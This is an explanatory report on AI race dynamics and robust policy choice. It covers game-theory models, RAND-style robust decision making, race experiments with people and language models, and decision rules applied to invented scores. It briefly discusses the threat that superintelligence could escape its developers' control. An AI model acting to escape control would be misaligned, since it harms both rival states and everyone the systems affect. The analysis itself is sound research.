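# AI competition policies that hold up under different kinds of race

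## What does it mean for a policy to hold up across different AI races?

AI competition policy covers the choices governments and companies make about their rivals in AI development, including whether to slow down or speed up, what to disclose, what to sell and when to talk. Most of these choices look wise only under certain assumptions about the rivalry. A ban on chip sales, for example, might preserve a safe lead in one kind of race but push a trailing rival to cut corners in another. A robust policy performs acceptably across many plausible conditions, even if it is not the best in any of them. Analysts have mostly looked for such policies in fields like water supply, energy and coastal flooding, where planners also have to commit to a plan before they know what conditions they will face.

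### Who competes, and for what

Companies compete for customers and researchers, and to build the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States, and Alibaba is among the large developers in China. The two governments also have a stake in this competition. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026), by Volz and Metz of The New York Times, describes a race that both countries regard as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. The article reports that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead. The clearest American advantage is in compute, the chips and data centers developers use to train and run AI models.

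The prize in an AI race is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence. AGI usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, while superintelligence means systems that greatly exceed people in nearly all such work. The first to build these systems might gain a large military lead and advances in medicine and science. The systems might also escape their developers' control, which would harm both the winner and the loser of the race.

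Politicians from both US parties describe AI competition as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, among other examples, a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." But the competitors may not all be pursuing the same goal. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

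### Why nobody can say which race it is

Race structure means the features that determine how rivals' choices interact: the size of the lead, the value of winning, whom a disaster would harm, and what each side can observe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies several of these features in a model of two states and arrives at four strategic worlds, ranging from one where both states pause to one where both race.

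People who study AI races disagree about which game the rivals are playing. Critics of a pause tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead for a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The difference matters for policy because good evidence that a rival has stopped may be enough to end the race in a trust dilemma, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a government with that evidence would see a chance to pull ahead, and the payoffs would have to change before anyone stopped. It is hard to tell which game the rivals are in by watching them, since a state that races out of fear builds much the same data centers as one that races out of ambition.

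When AGI will arrive is just as uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the main forecasts. As of early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from compute pointed to the 2030s, and some heads of leading laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters' track record on AGI can't be checked either, because AGI happens only once and hasn't happened yet.

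The political setting could also take several forms. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four, including a lightly regulated world much like the present one, a US national project that races to control AI development worldwide, and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by sabotage. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) address a related dispute over whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

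Decision analysts call this condition deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. AI competition involves all three problems. The dispute over prisoner's and trust dilemmas is about the model. The probabilities are also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys that include one in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10 percent or more, but they warn that such surveys face significant model uncertainty. As for values, two officials could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe a strategic victory is worth.

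A worse problem may be "radical uncertainty," in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events, let alone give them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI. No method of choosing among listed possibilities fully avoids this problem, including the one described next.

### Testing policies instead of predicting the race

Analysts usually use evidence to make a best estimate of the future, and the government picks the policy that does best under that estimate. This "predict, then act" approach works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that when predictions are inaccurate or disputed, the approach tends to produce either gridlock, because people argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or overconfidence in a policy that fails if the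 forecast is wrong.

Robust decision making (RDM), which RAND researchers developed, turns the order around. It begins with the policies and asks what would have to be true for each of them to fail:

1. List the policies under consideration, and the goals they should meet.
2. List plausible worlds. They need not be likely, and they should include the worlds that the different parties to the argument believe in.
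3. Score each policy in each world, usually by running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions.
4. Look for failures, and for what the worlds with failures have in common.
5. Revise the policies to repair those weaknesses, or decide that the repair costs too much, and test again.

RAND applied this method to a water plan in Southern California. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency adopted a 25-year plan that relied on far more groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases with different climates, costs and degrees of success in carrying it out. A case counted as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases, and it did worst when less rain, less water seeping into the aquifers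 and a larger climate effect on imported water occurred together. Keeping the same early steps but reviewing the plan every five years, and changing it if a shortage loomed, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 cases.

The method can also reverse a conclusion. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that after a large attack, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. RAND's analysts treated that payment as unknown, let it range from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, and varied 17 parameters in all over thousands of runs. The guarantee saved money across most of the range, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion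 under almost any assumption other than zero. This case is closer to an AI race than the water plan is, because the difficult unknown was what other people would decide to do.

Still, the analogy has limits. Unlike rainfall, a rival government may change course because of the policy being tested, so a score for "export controls in a close race" already includes a guess about how the rival will react. Adaptive plans also need time between the warning and the damage. A review every five years suits an aquifer but would be useless in a race where the lead is six months. And AI has no equivalent of the decades of hydrological data behind the water model.

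### Three claims that sound alike

"This policy holds up" can mean that it is best on average, that it is never terrible, or that it is acceptable in almost every kind of race. People easily confuse these claims, and which policy qualifies can depend on which one is meant. The invented scores below illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 100, treating 50 as the lowest acceptable score.

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Average | Worst score | Worlds with 50 or more |
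|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 3 |
| Cautious | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Mixed | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 52 | 20 | 4 |

The bold policy is best on average, the cautious one has the least bad worst case, and the mixed one is acceptable in the most worlds, so which one counts as "robust" depends on how the word is defined.

Each claim also depends on a judgment that isn't in the table. The averages give all five worlds equal weight. If World 5 had a probability of 60 percent and each of the others 10 percent, the bold policy's average would drop to 40 and the cautious policy would win with 45. Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on those weights. Counting the worlds where a policy is acceptable avoids weights, but the result depends on the standard. Lowering it from 50 to 45 would make the cautious policy acceptable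 in every world instead of none. The count also depends on how the worlds are listed, since splitting World 1 into ten slight variants would make it count ten times. Looking only at the worst case requires neither weights nor a standard, but a single world, however far-fetched, can then determine the result.

All three meanings appear in writing about AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, holds that prevention spending is still worthwhile in expected-value calculations about existential risk, which is a claim about averages. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, which is close to "never terrible." Sarma and colleagues look for strategies that perform reasonably well across multiple plausible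 futures. A reader could accept any one of these positions and reject the other two.

A policy can sometimes be ruled out because another does as well in every world and better in some. Among the policies that remain, there is seldom one that does best in every world. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

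### Five policies to compare

Five policies come up again and again in proposals for managing AI competition:

- Verification research develops ways for one party to check that another is keeping an AI agreement.
- Openness about compute means that companies or governments disclose what chips and data centers they have, and perhaps what they use them for.
- Crisis channels are hotlines and agreed procedures through which rivals can quickly explain an alarming event before either side misreads it.
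- Shared safety research lets competitors exchange methods for keeping AI systems under control while each keeps its other advances to itself.
- Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, in order to limit a rival's compute.

Only export controls aim to slow a rival down. The other four policies mainly aim to make rivalry less dangerous, though they can also shift the balance between rivals.

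### How little formal analysis exists

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that runs a full robust decision analysis of policies like these, scoring each one in many simulated races. Other fields have such studies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 versions of the models that link the economy and the climate and finds the best emissions policy for each. It then looks for the one of those 100 policies with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available result. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies RDM to the mix of munitions that the US military should buy.

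Some work on AI comes close to this. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worth having in any scenario, such as technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, from those that are worthwhile only under certain assumptions, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. They reason in prose, without running a model, and mostly consider when AGI might arrive rather than how rivals' choices interact. Mengesha uses RDM as a way of thinking about AI companies' safety policies and proposes a public registry where laboratories, cloud providers and agencies would file their planned responses to specified emergencies, but the paper contains no simulations. Roussel and colleagues do have a formal model, but its states can only pause or race. It shows which combinations of those choices are stable, but it doesn't include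 policies such as a hotline or an export ban.

Role-playing games offer another kind of evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act out an AI race. Its facilitators conclude in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that governance proposals should work across a wide range of events and trajectories. This advice is sensible and draws on real experience, but a few people around a table can play through only a small number of futures.

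*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes the same gap and suggests filling it with an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios for think tanks to test their plans against. Until someone builds such a model, comparisons of the five policies have to rest on small game-theory models, historical cases and argument. The proposal acknowledges that if think tanks shared a model, those that now make different mistakes might make the same ones.

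## What kinds of race might this be?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three of its standard two-player games cover much of the disagreement about AI races. In the versions below, State A picks a row and State B picks a column. Each cell gives A's ranking of the outcome and then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

### Three classic games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race alone and build up a lasting lead.

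| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A prefers racing whether B pauses (4 over 3) or races (2 over 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although a joint pause would have given each of them 3. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

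*The Manhattan Trap* describes the AI race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each on their own.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth less than a joint pause, perhaps because a system built in a hurry might escape its developer's control. This game has two equilibria, one where both states pause and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If we treat the rankings as amounts, A should pause when it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. The confidence A needs rises quickly as the outcome of pausing alone gets worse. If pausing alone were worth -5 instead of 1, A would need to be at least seven-eighths sure that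 B would pause.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both states, so a state that is sure its rival will race would rather let it win. In each of the two equilibria, one state races and the other gives way. Both therefore want to look as if they can't stop. Trying to calm the race by building trust can backfire, because good evidence that a rival will hold back gives a state a reason to race, whereas in a stag hunt the same evidence can end the race.

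### Trading safety for speed

Players in these games either race or don't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, measured as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity," which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

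Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger team leads by 0.3. The weaker team can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the stronger team's. If the stronger team's safety is s and enmity is e, the weaker team gets (1 - e) × s by losing and slightly less than s - 0.3 by overtaking. The weaker team does better by overtaking when e × s is greater than 0.3, so the stronger team has to keep its safety at or below 0.3 divided by e. With enmity of 0.5, that means a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent chance of disaster. With enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The weaker team never wins in this example, and all of the danger comes from the stronger team lowering its safety to avoid being overtaken.

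According to its abstract, *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can also raise the danger. But the model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than watching a hated rival succeed, so fear of catastrophe can't outweigh fear of losing. The main dispute about a pause is now whether it could.

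### How the four strategic worlds arise

Roussel and colleagues drop that restriction. Their two states, which they call the Frontrunner and the Laggard, each choose to pause or to race, and five quantities determine what follows:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the Frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 - W, so it gets nothing in a winner-takes-all race.
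- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 4 means that a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the effect of a lead. When it is close to 0, the state that is ahead almost always wins.
- Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster.

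When both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(-Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. At that σ, if the two states are equal, the lone racer wins 82 percent of the time. A state's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs from winning and losing, each weighted by the probability of that outcome and by the winner's chance of avoiding disaster.

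Working through these formulas for two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, gives the following payoffs to each state:

| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | -0.18 | -0.31 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | -0.53 | -1.08 | -1.04 | Both pause |

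The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and belongs to the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where a mutual race is the only stable outcome. The middle row is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. The bottom row is Safe Harmony, where each state does better by pausing, no matter what its rival does. The rows differ only in how bad a disaster is compared with the prize, not in the technology or the rivals' relative strength.

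Subversion, the remaining world, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the Frontrunner leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and C is 2. The Laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone, and it considers that worth the risk. The Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather make sure that its win is safe. This resembles a game of chicken in which the leader always gives way. With this lead, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Both states race when C is lower and pause when it is higher.

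A higher C moves the states toward a joint pause. A smaller winner's advantage has the same effect, because losing to a safe rival hurts less. So does more technological uncertainty, because cutting corners then buys less of an edge. For two equal states, the boundaries shift as follows:

| Setting | Both race if C is below | Trust | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
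| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |

In practice, governments act on the value of C they believe in. Roussel and colleagues think this value is rising. They point to a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and to the AI safety institutes that governments then set up. They concede that room for a moratorium still looks limited. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because polls and declarations show concern about disaster but not how governments weigh it against winning. If officials come to believe that superintelligence is close, they may raise their estimates of both. Policy has also not moved in one direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,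 2026) describes the Trump administration as one of the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

The model also understates the drawbacks of pausing. When both states pause in the model, one of them still finishes the race and wins, with no risk. An actual moratorium would delay the benefits of superintelligence and could break down before anyone knew how to build it safely. The states also choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other does.

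### Racing and pacing over time

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

The model has two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past development, and the capability frontier is the level of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and preparedness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, the firms face a disaster hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, which never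 falls as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

The two most important patterns of behavior are racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold move forward together at speed g. If one firm is ahead, its rival races to catch up while the leader chooses when to slow down and wait.

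Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as valuable to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. They concentrate on strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, and find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
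|---|---|---|
| Below (1 - g)(α - β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 - g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get if they both race instead of both pacing. When the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so neither wants a joint slowdown. The low-hazard region therefore isn't a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. The public might still want a slowdown, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted harm to everyone else.

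The upper cutoff is the amount that going faster adds to a firm's profit growth when its rival's speed is fixed. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm that is slightly ahead does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows down, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt. In one example, the leader is level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

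Firms that choose repeatedly can also cooperate in ways that the one-shot games don't allow. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a broad class of profit functions and a hazard below a certain ceiling, permanent pacing from the safety threshold can be an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to racing. Each firm keeps to the slower speed because its rival will race forever if it doesn't. This threat works best when firms see each other's progress quickly. Faster safety progress also favors pacing.

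Whether the leader slows down also depends on the starting position, because capabilities already above the safety threshold keep creating danger during a pause. If safety is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting for it to catch up, and keeps racing even where pacing would have worked from a better starting point. Two firms could therefore miss their chance to slow down even if their goals and their trust in each other stayed the same. It is hard to say how close the real AI industry is to that point, because the model treats the safety threshold and the hazard as known, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

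### How people and language models behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race on people. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and paired them up as rival technology companies. In every round each player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

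| Payoff to the player in each round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners and tied players could have a setback that cost them all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

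Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. From the second round on, participants in these three groups chose Unsafe 64.0, 55.8 and 56.4 percent of the time, respectively. They chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment. They had also predicted a link between Unsafe choices and people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, but didn't find one.

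The rival's behavior was a better guide. In the fullest statistical model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others, the estimate is less than half as large and just short of statistical significance.

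The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant when the model leaves out first-round choices. When the player's own last move was Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction. The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between players, but much less to the idea that falling behind causes it.

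The experiment also does not show how people act when a whole society is at stake. A setback in its race hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the loser as well as the winner. The stakes were only a few pounds, and the players were individuals, without ministries, shareholders or intelligence services to advise them.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player race. They compared 420 records of play, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google Gemini models.

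Claude Opus 5 played differently from people despite a similar average. Pham and colleagues grouped the game records by sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every game by Opus fell into two. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to the stated risk far more sharply than people did. Instructions had an even larger effect. In the models tested for this, changing the prompt from the most cautious description of the company's executive to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points.

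It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues ran their detailed comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how the race stood after a move only 22 percent of the time. In tests of AI policies on thousands of simulated rivals, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt could decide whether a policy appears to work.

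### Is there a race to superintelligence at all?

All of these models assume at least two sides that want to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this describes the United States and China. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. They argue that even the United States has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

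Those who think the race is real can point to what Chinese companies say. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, responded by citing Wu's roadmap and arguing that an American pause would hand China an enormous advantage. China's government could also have a secret program. And China might become a rival without aiming for superintelligence from the start. If ordinary commercial competition keeps its companies about six months behind the American leaders, Beijing could decide to race late and still be close.

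The Alibaba announcement is evidence about one company, but only weak evidence about the Chinese government, which would have to decide whether to accept a pause. On the public record, Rendall and colleagues have the better case about Beijing's present aims. Their case is a weaker guide to the future, which they partly acknowledge when they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American view that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

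The model of Roussel and colleagues shows how much a mistake about this could matter. If the United States and China are modeled as equal states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 4, each one's best choice is to race when it believes the other is racing and to pause when it believes the other is pausing. A false belief on one side can therefore start a race that neither wanted, and the race will then seem to confirm the belief.

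In the model, both states value winning equally, but the formulas also work if they don't. A state with W = 0, which would lose nothing if its rival won safely, always prefers to pause. If the United States is ahead of such a rival by 0.2, it does better to pause too, however low its C. It would race only if C were below about 1.4 and it wrongly thought that its rival was racing. Mistaking a racing rival for a pausing one is also dangerous, because a state that pauses alone gets the worst outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

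### The questions that policy results depend on

- How bad do the decision-makers think a disaster would be, compared with the value of winning?
- How much does a side lose if its rival wins safely?
- How large is the lead, and how much can cutting corners or luck change the result?
- Does a disaster harm everyone, or mainly the side that causes it?
- Can each side see what the other is doing soon enough to respond?
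- How far are AI capabilities already ahead of safety?
- Does every rival want to win this race, and does each side judge the other's aims correctly?

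## How do regret, satisficing and maximin rank the same policies?

A government that can't answer these questions still has to choose a policy. If it can at least estimate how well each policy would do in each kind of race, it can use a decision rule to choose between them. Statisticians and economists developed the best-known rules in the mid-twentieth century, and each takes only a line or two of arithmetic.

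### The rules and their origins

Let u(p, w) be the score of policy p in world w, where higher is better, and let n be the number of worlds.

| Rule | What to calculate for each policy | Which policy to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | The sum of u(p, w) over all worlds, divided by n | The one with the highest average |
| Maximin | The smallest u(p, w) in any world | The one with the highest minimum |
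| Minimax regret | The largest regret in any world, where regret is the best score any policy gets in w, minus u(p, w) | The one with the lowest maximum |
| Satisficing | The number of worlds where u(p, w) is at least t, a chosen threshold | The one with the highest count |

The simple average treats all worlds as equally likely. The usual argument for it is the "principle of insufficient reason," under which people should give possibilities equal weight if they have no reason to think one is more likely than another.

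Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) uses losses instead of scores, so his version minimizes the largest expected loss. Wald accepted that averaging is best when the probabilities are known, but he thought it generally reasonable to guard against the largest expected loss in the many problems where the probabilities don't exist or nobody knows them. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, this is the same as averaging with the "least favorable" probabilities, meaning those that make the best achievable average as bad as possible. Maximin is therefore equivalent to assuming the worst probabilities, even though nobody has to specify them.

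Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and proposed measuring losses against the best result available in the same world, which gives minimax regret. He thought an individual always has some probabilities in mind and so doesn't need such a rule. But the members of a group, such as a cabinet divided over what kind of AI race it is in, may hold very different beliefs, and minimax regret limits how bad the group's choice can look to any one of them. Savage later lost faith in the approach, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency.

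Satisficing goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he saw no evidence that people facing complex choices can work out all the payoffs and probabilities that the other rules require. He suggested sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon's own rule requires an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and he noted that there may not be one. Later analysts have usually counted the worlds where a policy passes, which is the version in the table above.

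### Four policies in four worlds

Suppose the leading state in a two-state AI race is choosing among four policies: doing nothing new, tightening export controls on chips, funding research on verifying AI agreements, or seeking binding joint limits on AI development now. The columns below are the four worlds of Roussel and colleagues: Safe Harmony (both states pause), Trust (each pauses only if it expects the other to), Subversion (only the trailing state races) and Preemption (both race). The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented to make the rules disagree.

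| Policy | Safe Harmony | Trust | Subversion | Preemption | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 80 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Tight export controls | 60 | 25 | 75 | 35 | 48.75 | 25 |
| Verification research | 82 | 70 | 45 | 18 | 53.75 | 18 |
| Joint limits now | 90 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 41.25 | 5 |

Joint limits work well when both states want to stop and badly when a rival would cheat. Export controls slow a trailing state that is racing, but in Trust they increase the suspicion that could start a race. Verification research is most useful in Trust, where reassurance can prevent a race.

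Verification research beats doing nothing in all four worlds, so no sensible rule would rank doing nothing above it. This result comes from the assumption, built into the scores, that the research costs little and does no harm. There is a real choice to make between the other policies.

Verification research has the highest simple average, at (82 + 70 + 45 + 18) / 4 = 53.75. Export controls would have a higher average than verification research if the probability of Preemption exceeded about 42 percent and the other three worlds shared the rest equally.

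Export controls rank first under maximin because their worst score, 25 in Trust, is higher than verification research's worst, 18 in Preemption. Only worst scores count under this rule, so verification research's 45-point lead in Trust does not affect the ranking.

Minimax regret starts with the best score in each column: 90 in Safe Harmony, 70 in Trust, 75 in Subversion and 35 in Preemption. A policy's regret in each column is the best score minus the policy's own score.

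| Policy | Safe Harmony | Trust | Subversion | Preemption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 10 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Tight export controls | 30 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Verification research | 8 | 0 | 30 | 17 | 30 |
| Joint limits now | 0 | 10 | 65 | 30 | 65 |

Verification research has the smallest maximum regret, 30, so minimax regret picks it. It is the best policy in only one of the four worlds, but it is never far behind the best one. Its low score in Preemption counts for less than it does under maximin, because even the best policy scores only 35 there.

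Satisficing can pick any of three policies, depending on the threshold. The table shows how many worlds each policy passes in.

| Policy | Threshold of 25 | Threshold of 45 | Threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tight export controls | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Verification research | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Joint limits now | 2 | 2 | 1 |

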